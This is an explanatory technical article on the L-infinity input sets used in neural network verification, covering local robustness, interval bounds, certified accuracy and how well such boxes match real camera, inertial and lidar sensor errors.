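# L-infinity perturbation models in neural network verification and their limits for realistic sensor noise

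## What a verifier proves, and about which inputs

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove how a trained neural network will behave. A proof can cover an infinite set of inputs at once, while a test covers only one. The programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers. Many of their methods come from earlier work on proving ordinary software correct, and since 2020 their developers have compared them every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition.

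Much of the work on neural network verification concerns small disturbances of the input. A network receives a camera image as a long row of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, and a set of engine sensor readings as a shorter row. None of these numbers is exact. By default, a verifier allows for this by letting each number move up or down independently by at most some fixed amount. The resulting set of inputs is called an L-infinity ball. Researchers disagree about how well such a ball represents real sensor noise, which depends on the physics of the sensor. The disagreement depends on exactly what a verifier proves, so this section explains that first.

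### The question a verifier answers

A verification problem has three parts: a network f, a set C of possible inputs, and a property P that the output should have. The verifier has to settle whether

P(f(x)) holds for every x in C.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) states the problem as proving that a network's output satisfies a property P for every input in a set C. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls C the precondition and P the postcondition, and other work calls C the "input specification" or "threat model". All three names for C mean the perturbation set, the changed inputs for which P must hold. Whoever poses the problem chooses this set, and the proof does not check whether it contains the inputs the network will meet in use.

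*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest competition's benchmarks, whose networks take several kinds of input. One family of networks, ACAS Xu, takes five numbers about an aircraft and a nearby intruder and outputs advice on how the aircraft should turn. Another set, from Collins Aerospace, takes a time series of sensor measurements and estimates how much life a mechanical part has left. Its perturbation set allows between 2 and 16 of the readings to shift by between 5% and 40%. Other networks take photographs of traffic signs.

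### Local robustness

The property that verifiers check most often is local robustness: small changes to one particular input should not change the network's answer. Take an input c, say a photograph from a test set, with label y. The network gives every label a score and answers with the highest. It is locally robust at c with radius ε if

for every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, the highest score in f(x) belongs to y.

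The double bars stand for distance, and the radius ε is the largest distance allowed. For images, people often write ε in 8-bit grey levels, so 8/255 means eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Papers define y differently. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the true label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), which gives sensor noise as one reason for wanting robustness, uses the network's own prediction at c. The two definitions agree when the network classifies c correctly. When it misclassifies c, it can be robust only under the second definition, for example by labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign over the whole ball. Even with the true label, as Yang and Rinard point out in their lecture *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, the specification covers only a local region and requires only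 that the output be stable there.

Yang and Rinard also restate the definition as a minimization problem, which is easier to compute with. For each rival label, the margin is the score of y minus the rival's score. The network is robust exactly when, for every rival, the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is above zero.

### Three distances and three balls

Everything now hangs on how one measures the distance between x and c. Write z for the difference x − c, with elements z₁ to zₙ. The usual measures are three norms:

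- L1 adds up the absolute changes: |z₁| + … + |zₙ|.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of z₁² + … + zₙ².
- L-infinity is the largest single change: the maximum of |z₁|, …, |zₙ|.

If one reading rises by 1 and another falls by 2, the L1 distance is 3, the L2 distance is √5 (about 2.24), and the L-infinity distance is 2.

With two inputs, the points within distance ε of c form a shape in the plane. Under L1 it is a diamond with corners directly above, below, left and right of c. Under L2 it is a disc, and under L-infinity it is a square with sides parallel to the axes. The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square. Their boundaries all meet at the diamond's corners, where one input has changed by ε and the other is unchanged.

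The L-infinity ball is a box. If the largest change is at most ε, then every change is at most ε, so each xᵢ lies between cᵢ − ε and cᵢ + ε. Conversely, if every xᵢ lies in its interval, the largest change is at most ε. The ball is therefore exactly the set of inputs formed by choosing each element from its own interval, independently of the others. A box in general may have intervals of different widths, but in the L-infinity ball every half-width is ε. Under L1 or L2, the elements cannot be chosen independently, because a large change in one leaves less room for changes in the others.

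Albarghouthi illustrates the difference between the L2 and L-infinity norms with a handwritten 7 whose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Adding one white dot to the black background gives an image at distance 1 from the original under both norms. But the L-infinity ball of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images, because every pixel may change as much as the dot did, whereas the L2 ball allows large changes in only a few pixels. This difference in size grows with the number of inputs. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 elements, so a corner of its L-infinity ball, where every element has changed by the full ε, is √3072 ε, or about 55ε, from the original in L2 (straight-line) distance.

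### A network small enough to check by hand

Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs and two hidden units. The hidden units are ReLUs, the most common kind: a ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The first unit computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the second b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the output is −a − b. The property to prove is that the output stays above −5. Adding 5 turns this into a margin that should stay above zero:

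m = 5 − a − b.

At the input (0, 0), both hidden units output 0 and the margin is 5. If each input can change by up to ε = 1, then each lies in the interval from −1 to 1.

Interval propagation bounds m with the least computation. It pushes the intervals through the network one operation at a time. For a sum, it adds the lower ends and adds the upper ends. For a ReLU, it applies the ReLU to both ends, which gives valid bounds because a ReLU never decreases as its input increases. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does −x₁ − x₂. After the ReLUs, a and b each lie between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 and at most 5. Since the lower bound is positive, the property holds for every input in the square.

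The bound is correct but not tight. The margin m could fall to 1 only if a and b were both 2, but one of them is always 0, because a is positive only when x₁ + x₂ is positive and b only when it is negative. Their sum is |x₁ + x₂|, which is at most 2, so the true margin never drops below 3. Interval propagation gives a looser bound because it tracks a range for each quantity but not how the quantities depend on one another. Albarghouthi's smallest example of this problem is a network that computes x − x. The answer is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the intervals give a range from −1 to 1.

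At radius 1 the slack does no harm. At larger radii it does.

| Radius around (0, 0) | Margin range from intervals | True margin range | Intervals alone | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 | proved | property holds |
| 2 | −3 to 5 | 1 to 5 | undecided | property holds |
| 3 | −7 to 5 | −1 to 5 | undecided | property fails, for example at (3, 3) |

The last row also depends on the norm. Within radius 3, the sum x₁ + x₂ can reach 6 in the L-infinity ball, 3√2 (about 4.24) in the L2 ball, and 3 in the L1 ball. The smallest margins are −1, about 0.76 and 2, respectively, so at this point and radius the network is robust under the L2 and L1 norms but not under L-infinity.

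### Proved, refuted, undecided

A verifier returns one of three results, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the set. "Refuted" means that the verifier has found a counterexample, an input in the set for which the property fails, such as (3, 3) in the toy network. "Undecided" means that the verifier has done neither. A failed proof does not necessarily indicate a weakness in the network. In the middle row of the table, the property was true, but the method was too coarse to prove it. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove the property either.

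A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Interval propagation is sound because its range always contains the true one, even when it is too wide. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample. Interval propagation is not complete, but splitting the inputs into cases can make it so. For example, at radius 2, if x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, then b is 0, a is at most 4, and the margin is at least 1. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or less, the same argument holds with a and b exchanged. Both cases are safe, so the property holds.

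Each ReLU that might switch within the set can double the number of cases, so n of them may need 2ⁿ, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The method is still usable in practice because many units never switch inside a small set. If we instead take the box of radius 1 around (2, 2) in the toy network, x₁ + x₂ stays between 2 and 6, the first unit is always on, the second is always off, and there is nothing to split. A wider box lets more units switch, which adds cases. Difficulty also depends on the margin by which a property holds or fails. In the experiments of Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), properties with a wide margin were easy to settle and those with a narrow one were much harder.

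The 2026 competition gives a sense of how much case splitting helps. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with case splitting, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry with no splitting, searched for counterexamples, then tried one kind of bound propagation followed by an optimised version of it. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Weaker hardware and benchmarks on which it returned nothing explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

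Soundness and completeness are properties of a method, but the program that implements it can have bugs. In their competition, Ladner and colleagues therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong result and award 10 for a right one, and some benchmarks have answers that their makers know in advance. One entry, SobolBox, reports "proved" based on sampled outputs, which its own author describes as unsound. Many proofs also assume exact real numbers, while computers round, so an input very close to the boundary can satisfy the property in the proof and violate it on the machine, or the reverse. Starting this year, the organisers accept a counterexample only if it lies inside the stated set, with no tolerance, and violates the property when they run the network themselves.

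### Certified accuracy

A verifier proves robustness for single inputs, so researchers summarize a whole network by its certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at that radius.

Suppose the toy network has four test inputs, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a positive margin is correct for all of them. The margins are 5, 3, 1 and −1, so ordinary accuracy is three in four. At radius 1, interval bounds prove the first two inputs robust. The third has a counterexample, (3, 3), within that radius, and the fourth is already misclassified, so certified accuracy is two in four. At radius 2, only (0, 0) is still robust, and interval bounds cannot prove it. Certified accuracy is then one in four with a complete verifier and zero with interval bounds.

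Certified accuracy is thus a lower bound that depends on the verifier as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues report results for two image classifiers, one a wider version of the other, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They used a radius of 2/255 and a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network classified 83.54% of the images correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the images undecided. The figures for the wider network were 85.37%, 60.28% and 14.33%. A misclassified image already counts as a counterexample, so the undecided images should all be ones that the network classified correctly. The true robust share then lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, the wider network could be the more robust of the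 two even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

### How far a certificate reaches

A proof of local robustness, or certificate, covers only the stated set around the stated input. For the toy network, a certificate at (0, 0) with radius 2 gives no information about (2.1, 0), where the property holds with a margin of 2.9, or about (3, 3), where it fails.

A certificate at one input also does not carry over to another. Katz and colleagues checked five arbitrary points of a single ACAS Xu network, all with the same radius, and asked whether any score could change by 0.01 or more. They proved that none could at three of the points and found that one could at the other two. They also considered a global property, which compares every pair of nearby inputs in a whole region. Checking it requires two copies of the network in one problem, and at the time their tool could handle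 only a few dozen units this way, compared with several hundred for the local property. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), global verifiers still do not reach the network sizes that local ones do, and the common practice is to estimate global robustness from the balls around a sample of inputs. The next camera frame is not in that sample, so any conclusion about it from the certified inputs is a statistical inference, even if each certificate is rigorous.

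## How sensor noise behaves

An L-infinity ball describes a sensor's errors exactly only if they have four properties. The errors must be bounded, independent of one another, equal in size everywhere in a picture, whether bright or dark, and additive, meaning that the sensor adds an error to the true value regardless of what that value is. Rounding errors come close to having all four properties, but most other errors lack at least one.

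### From photons to a number

During an exposure, photons strike a camera pixel and release electrons. The electronics convert the collected charge to a voltage and amplify it, and a converter rounds the result to a whole number. EMVA Standard 1288 (European Machine Vision Association, 2021) describes this process and sets out a common procedure for measuring and reporting camera noise.

The first source of error is photon noise, or shot noise, which comes from the light itself, so no camera design can remove it. Photons arrive at random, so even under perfectly steady light the count differs from one exposure to the next. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) is also N and whose standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is √N. Photon noise therefore grows with the signal.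 It is independent between pixels and between frames, and it has no upper limit, although large deviations are very rare.

Read noise comes from the circuits that read out and amplify the charge. EMVA models it as a normal distribution with the same spread at every signal level, so it is present even with the lens cap on. It has no strict limit, and in the simple model every pixel draws a new, independent value in every frame. Heat also frees electrons, even in the dark, which adds a Poisson error that grows with exposure time and, in most sensors, with temperature.

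Rounding, or quantisation, comes last, and its error is never more than half a level. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, its variance is 1/12 of a squared level and its standard deviation is about 0.29 levels.

Some errors stay the same from frame to frame. Each pixel has its own small offset in the dark and its own sensitivity to light, and engineers call the resulting pattern fixed-pattern noise. EMVA prefers "nonuniformity" because the pattern does not vary in time. The standard separates fixed errors from changing ones using two frames taken at the same exposure. Subtracting one frame from the other cancels the fixed pattern, and half the variance of the difference is the variance of the changing noise. Averaging many frames instead reduces the changing noise and leaves the pattern. A network that processes video therefore receives the same pattern in every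 frame, and averaging its outputs over time will not remove the pattern's effect.

The pattern need not be independent between pixels. In CMOS sensors, the type in nearly all current cameras, whole rows or columns may read slightly high or low, and under the standard, makers report row, column and single-pixel variation separately. A few defective pixels may deviate far more than the rest. Pixels in the same row can also share an error that changes from frame to frame. In *CARD*, Nezakati, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) photographed 100 scenes with an industrial colour camera that reads its sensor row by row, and found visible bands along the rows at high amplification. The amount of noise also varies across a chip. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) fits a separate noise distribution to each pixel and finds different variances.

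### The Poisson-Gaussian model

Shot noise and read noise are independent of each other, so their variances add. For a pixel that collects N electrons on average, with a read noise of r electrons,

variance = N + r².

This is the Poisson-Gaussian model. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, cite Foi and colleagues' 2008 paper on fitting it to single photographs as their example of a physical camera model. To express the variance in grey levels, multiply the number of electrons by the gain K, the number of levels per electron. A mean signal of x = KN levels above the dark level then has

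variance = K²(N + r²) + 1/12 = Kx + (K²r² + 1/12),

where the 1/12 is for rounding. The variance is a straight line in the signal. EMVA uses this to measure a camera: plot variance against mean signal at many exposures, and the slope of the line gives the gain while the height at zero signal gives the read noise. Papers on image processing often write the same line as ax + b. In *RPG-VST* (2026), each colour plane of the sensor has its own a and b.

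With a read noise of 3 electrons, a pixel holding 10,000 electrons has a variance of 10,009 and a standard deviation of about 100, while a pixel holding 100 electrons has a variance of 109 and a standard deviation of about 10.4. The brighter pixel has more noise in absolute terms but much less relative to its signal, about 1% compared with 10%.

Suppose 10,000 electrons fill an 8-bit scale, so that each electron adds 0.0255 levels. Ignoring rounding and clipping, the spreads become 2.55 levels for the bright pixel and 0.27 for the dark one. The dark pixel's noise is then slightly smaller than the rounding error, which is one reason to digitise more finely before reducing to 8 bits. Most cameras encode these linear levels before storing them, roughly by raising the fraction of full scale to the power 1/2.2, which gives more of the 256 levels to the shadows. Near full scale, one linear level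 becomes 0.45 encoded levels, while at 1% of full scale it becomes 5.6. After this gamma encoding, the spreads are 1.16 levels for the bright pixel and 1.49 for the dark one, so the dark pixel now has slightly more noise, whereas the bright pixel had about nine times more before encoding.

In low light, the camera raises the gain. If 100 electrons fill the scale, each is worth 2.55 levels, and everything grows accordingly:

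| Electrons that fill the scale | Electrons in the pixel | Spread in electrons | Spread in levels, linear | Spread in levels, gamma-encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 2.55 | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 31.8 | 0.81 | 1.29 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10.4 | 0.27 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.4 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.4 | 11.1 | about 18 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.2 | 8.1 | no single figure |

The pixel with 100 electrons appears in both settings. Its noise is the same in electrons, but the higher gain makes that noise a hundred times larger in linear levels. In the last row, the spread exceeds the signal, and the encoding curve bends too sharply for one number to describe the spread after encoding. The correct encoded level is 31. A reading one spread too high gives about 60, and a reading one spread too low falls below black, so the camera records 0.

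Clipping, the last of these effects, changes the average of the noise as well as its spread. In a truly black pixel, half of the noise values would be negative, and clipping turns all of these into 0. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz calculate that this reduces the apparent spread by 29%. Because only the positive errors remain, a black pixel also reads too bright on average, by about 0.4 of the original spread. The shift can be far larger in processed photographs. In the dark red and blue parts of photos from a Galaxy S6 Edge phone at two of its sensitivity settings, Song and Rodríguez Muñoz found average errors between 69 and 124 levels.

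The model is also least accurate in very low light, where noise matters most. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, found that noise from the camera's electronics, which earlier methods largely ignored, strongly affects readings in near-darkness. The straight line is a good starting point for a well-lit raw image, but a single normal distribution for all noise other than photon noise is too simple for a night scene.

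### Covariance and demosaicing

Apart from row and column effects, the noise described so far is independent from pixel to pixel. Covariance measures how the noise in two pixels varies together. Let n₁ and n₂ be the noise in two pixels, each with an average of zero. Their covariance is the average of the product n₁n₂. It is positive if the two tend to be too high together and too low together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

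A covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of elements, with the variances along its diagonal. For the previous section's 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 elements, the matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries. In practice, people estimate a smaller matrix. Nezakati and colleagues took frames with the lens cap on, reduced them to brightness values, cut them into 8-by-8 patches and computed a single 64-by-64 matrix from all the patches, assuming that the noise behaves the same way across the sensor.

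Most of the noise correlation in an ordinary colour photo seems to come from demosaicing. A sensor's pixels measure brightness, not colour, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them. In the usual Bayer pattern, a quarter of the pixels record red, a quarter blue and half green (*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling*, 2025). Demosaicing software then fills in the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours.

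A one-dimensional example shows the effect on noise. Let each pixel in a row have independent noise with variance σ², and replace each value by the average of itself and its two neighbours:

mᵢ = (nᵢ₋₁ + nᵢ + nᵢ₊₁) / 3.

The variance of each average is 3σ²/9 = σ²/3, so the noise in a single pixel has become smaller. But m₁ and m₂ share two of their three ingredients, n₁ and n₂. When one multiplies the averages out, the products of different pixels' noise average to zero, and only the two shared terms remain. The covariance is therefore 2σ²/9, and dividing by σ²/3 gives a correlation of 2/3. Averages two pixels apart share one ingredient and have a correlation of 1/3, and from three pixels on they share none and are again independent. For three neighbouring pixels, the covariance matrix is σ²/9 times

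| | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| m₂ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| m₃ | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Real demosaicing keeps the sensor's measured values and interpolates only the missing ones, with weights that fall off with distance, so the noise correlations it produces are less regular. It also uses values from other colours, and the colour correction that follows mixes red, green and blue, so the noise in a pixel's three values becomes correlated too. The noise still doesn't persist over time, because each frame has new raw noise, which the processing spreads in the same way.

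Later processing stages also create errors that pixels share. Denoising software smooths fine grain but leaves smaller, blotchier errors, and it may remove real texture, an error that depends entirely on the scene. If it combines several frames, errors can also carry over from one frame to the next. Lossy compression such as JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding error is bounded, but each pattern covers the whole block, so rounding one number changes up to 64 pixels together. Video compression often predicts a frame from earlier ones and can repeat their errors.

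For this reason, EMVA limits the linear part of its standard to cameras whose noise is independent between pixels, and names demosaicing, denoising and edge sharpening as typical steps that break this condition. *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* reports that a linear model without preprocessing is no longer enough for a growing number of cameras. The standard now has a second, more general procedure for these cameras.

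### Measured correlations

Most measurements of noise in finished photographs use the Smartphone Image Denoising Dataset (SIDD), which pairs noisy photos from five phones with nearly noise-free versions of the same scenes. The difference between the two is the noise. From 39 of these photos, Song and Rodríguez Muñoz measured a correlation of 0.44 between neighbouring pixels in the same colour, both horizontally and vertically, and 0.36 between the colours at a single pixel. If two neighbouring pixels have equal noise spreads and one reads 10 levels too high, the other will read 4.4 too high on average. The average of the two has a spread 20% larger than if their errors were independent, so a network layer that adds up neighbouring pixels cancels less of the noise.

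The noise is correlated only between nearby pixels. *AP-BSN* (Lee, Son and Lee, 2022) found that the correlation falls with distance in much the same way on different phones, and that the noise in pixels about five apart is nearly independent. The newer measurements are consistent with this. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz imitated the noise by filtering independent random values. Narrowing the filter from 5 by 5 pixels to a single pixel made the error in spatial correlation almost seven times as large, while widening it beyond 5 by 5 gained little. A filter five pixels wide produces correlations up to four pixels away and none at five.

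The cause of the correlation is less settled. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) says that compression is often responsible. For SIDD, the evidence points to demosaicing. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) finds little correlation even between adjacent pixels in raw images, before any processing. Han and Yu (2023), in *NM-FlowGAN*, find nearly the same correlation across phones and sensitivity settings, as expected if the cause is demosaicing, which usually ignores those settings. Park, Oh and Cho (2026), in *TM-BSN*, show that the correlated pixels form a diamond centred on each pixel, which fits demosaicing's interpolation from near neighbours better than compression in fixed square blocks.

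Raw noise may not be independent in every camera, though. Nezakati and colleagues report strong correlations in frames taken with the lens cap on, using one industrial and one mirrorless camera. They combined red, green and blue into a brightness value at each pixel, so interpolation may have produced part of the correlation, but it would not explain the bands along rows. It seems fair to treat raw noise as nearly independent at ordinary settings and to check for row effects at high gain.

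The size of the noise varies much more than its correlation. In Song and Rodríguez Muñoz's figures for one setting per phone, the spread runs from 9.6 levels on an iPhone 7 to 31.8 on a Google Pixel at a much higher sensitivity. Even the smallest spread is well above the radius of 2/255 at which the competition's two image classifiers were tested. These pictures are unusually noisy, with many taken in dim light and rendered without the denoising a phone would normally apply. Han and Yu found that the spread also depends on the scene, even with the same phone, sensitivity and lighting, which they attribute to local adjustments during processing.

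A covariance matrix doesn't capture everything either. When Song and Rodríguez Muñoz replaced their measured noise distributions with normal ones of the same mean and variance at each brightness, the mismatch with real noise more than doubled, because real errors are lopsided and extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. Part of the measured "noise" also follows edges in the picture, which could be a real effect or could arise because the clean images are averages of many shots and so slightly softer.

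### Blur and exposure error

Blur and exposure error arise at the lens and shutter, before any of the noise above, and both can occur without randomness. Out-of-focus blur spreads each point of light over a small patch, so each pixel receives a weighted average of the light meant for it and its neighbours. The three-pixel average from above turns a sharp edge with levels 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 into 0, 0, 85, 170, 255, 255. The two pixels beside the edge are wrong by 85 levels, and the others are correct. The same blur changes nothing on a blank wall. The error is bounded, because an average stays within the range of its inputs, but where it falls depends on the scene. Blur from a badly focused lens recurs in every frame, while motion blur changes with the motion.

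An exposure error multiplies the light in every pixel by the same factor. With 10% too much light, a linear level of 200 becomes 220 and a level of 20 becomes 22. After gamma encoding, every level rises by about 4.4%, except the brightest, which clip. One number describes the whole error, however many pixels the image has, and the error can persist until the camera corrects its exposure.

### Inertial sensors and lidar

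Errors in other sensors can look quite different. A gyroscope measures how fast a device turns, and software adds up the readings to find which way the device points. Besides random noise, the readings contain a bias, an offset that stays nearly constant for a while and drifts with temperature and age. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second is tiny in any one reading, but after a minute the direction is off by 0.6 degrees. Independent noise of the same size, at 100 readings a second, would mostly cancel and leave an error of less than 0.01 degrees. The problem is worse with accelerometers because software must add up their readings twice to find a position, so a bias of 0.01 metres per second squared grows into an error of 18 metres within a minute.

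Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Dark, distant or mirror-like surfaces may return too little light, and the sensor then records no point, or a placeholder such as zero. A raindrop can produce a return at 3 metres when the wall behind it is at 40 metres. Such errors are rarely small, and they often affect neighbouring beams that hit the same surface. A missing point also shortens the list of measurements, and intervals around the original numbers cannot represent that change.

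The table sorts these errors by the four properties of the L-infinity ball. The sorting does not account for clipping, which trivially bounds every camera error by keeping 8-bit levels between 0 and 255.

| Error | Bounded? | Independent? | Equal in size everywhere? | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | No | Yes | No, grows with the square root of the signal | No, its size depends on the signal |
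| Read noise | No | Mostly | Roughly, before gamma encoding | Yes |
| Row noise | No | No, a whole row moves together | Roughly | Yes |
| Fixed pattern | Yes, for a given sensor and setting | Partly, rows and columns may share it | No, a few pixels deviate strongly | Offsets yes, sensitivity differences no |
| Quantisation | Yes, half a level | Nearly | Yes | Nearly |
| Noise after demosaicing and gamma encoding | No | No, shared over about five pixels and across colours | No | No |
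| Denoising residue | No | No | No, depends on texture | No |
| Compression error | Yes | No, shared within a block | No, depends on detail | No |
| Blur | Yes | No | No, largest at edges | No |
| Exposure error | Yes, if the factor is | No, one factor for all pixels | No, largest in bright areas | No, it multiplies |
| Inertial bias and drift | Per reading, usually | No, persists over time | No, differs by axis | Mostly |
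| Missing or shifted lidar returns | Only by the sensor's range | Often not | No | No, they replace the true value |

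## The case for bounding each input element separately

Most verification work uses the L-infinity ball, even though almost no sensor error has all four of its properties. Researchers who defend the ball argue that proofs over a box are comparatively easy to compute, that such a proof covers every pattern of small errors, and that a network should at least pass this test before anyone requires more of it. They don't usually argue that the ball resembles a particular sensor's errors.

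### Where the ball came from

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, even when people could not see the difference. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the L-infinity ball by the limited precision of sensors. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no reason to treat two inputs differently if every element differs by less than that. They therefore wanted the classifier to assign the same label whenever the largest change to any element was below some ε small enough for the sensor or storage format to discard.

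This argument fits rounding error and the radius the same paper used for GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. There ε was 0.007, about the smallest step of an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's input scale. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the paper used a much larger ε of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, a difference no camera would discard. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this radius on the grounds that each MNIST pixel mostly records ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits. The ball thus had two justifications from the start, one about what a sensor cannot record and one about what a person would ignore. Only the first concerns sensors, and it supports only very small radii.

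The ball also made attacks easy to compute. Take a linear score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Lowering it as much as possible means moving each xᵢ by ε against the sign of its weight, which takes ε|wᵢ| off the score. The box lets every element do this at once, so the worst drop is

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

or ε times the L1 norm of the weights. The largest change in any one element stays at ε however many elements there are, but the drop grows with their number. For a colour image with 3,072 elements, weights of size 0.01 and a radius of 8/255, it is about 0.96.

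A neural network's gradient gives a linear approximation of the network near any input. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and moves every input element by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25, this made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images. For a linear classifier, the method finds the exact worst case. One such classifier, trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the altered ones at the same ε.

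Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against this explanation. It found that an image and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. But the L1 formula does not depend on the explanation, and verifiers use it in a way that remains valid for nonlinear networks.

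Random noise in the same box does far less damage. If each of the 3,072 elements above varied independently and uniformly between −ε and ε, the score's standard deviation would be about 0.01, or 1/96 of the worst drop. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar gap in training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. For defenders of the box, this shows that random tests can miss the inputs that matter most. But most sensor errors are closer to the random noise in this experiment than to the attack.

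### The first verifiers

The first widely used verifiers for networks with hundreds of ReLUs appeared in 2017 and used the same L-infinity ball. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines local robustness with the L-infinity norm. Its program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable. An L-infinity ball directly gives such a program the starting bounds on its input variables.

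The bounds also reduce the number of ReLUs that need splitting. Reluplex combines the bounds of some variables to tighten those of others, which can show that a ReLU never switches and so needs no splitting. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening made it unnecessary to split the rest.

A wider box usually takes more work to verify. At one of the five ACAS Xu inputs tested, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. Computing time can therefore limit the radius, regardless of the sensor's properties.

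### A contract with the sensor designers

*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) described another verifier, which addressed sensors more directly. The aim was to compute the largest input error a network could tolerate and use that limit as a contract between two engineering teams. The network's designers assume that the error never exceeds the limit, and the sensors' designers guarantee that it doesn't, so each team can work without knowing the details of the other's design. Software engineers call this an assume-guarantee interface.

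The limit applies to every input at once, unlike local robustness, which concerns one. For each class m, Cheng and colleagues consider all inputs that the network assigns to m with a probability at least α times that of every other class. They then look for the smallest change to any of these inputs that makes k or more other classes at least as probable as m. The size of that change is the limit for class m, and the smallest limit over all classes is the limit for the network. Their experiments used k = 2, so a change within the limit could still push m from first place to second, whereas k = 1 would keep m in first place.

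In their contract, however, they measure the size of an error with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, rather than with a box. They chose it for simplicity and noted that other norms could also serve. A sensor designer usually knows the tolerance of each reading but not a limit on the total. One of their networks, which steers an agent in a simple game, has 27 inputs and a limit of 0.1537 at α = 1.1. If all 27 readings can be wrong at once, this limit guarantees safety only when each error is below 0.1537/27, or about 0.0057. The largest tolerable error per reading could be higher, up to 0.1537, but finding it would require solving the problem again with a box.

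The limit also depends on which inputs the contract covers. Raising α from 1.1 to 1.7 increased the limit from 0.1537 to 1.2730, because the contract then left out the inputs about which the network was less confident. A sensor team given only the second number would not know that it does not apply to those inputs. For a driving-game network with 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, the computation for one class took 37 minutes even with 360-way parallel computing.

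Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that separate limits on each input element do not generally cover changes like scaling or rotating the input. Electronic noise is difficult for a different reason: its usual models have no strict maximum, so a sensor designer can promise only with some probability that the noise will stay within a limit. Per-element limits are most useful where a reading has a guaranteed tolerance.

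### Why boxes are cheap to compute with

Interval propagation is simplest when a program tracks the centre and half-width of each interval. For a weighted sum, the new centre is the same weighted sum of the old centres, and the new half-width is the sum of |wᵢ|rᵢ, where rᵢ is the half-width of input i. This is the L1 formula with a separate radius for each input. Propagating the intervals through a layer takes roughly as much computation as running the layer twice, and the result is another box that can be used as input to the next layer.

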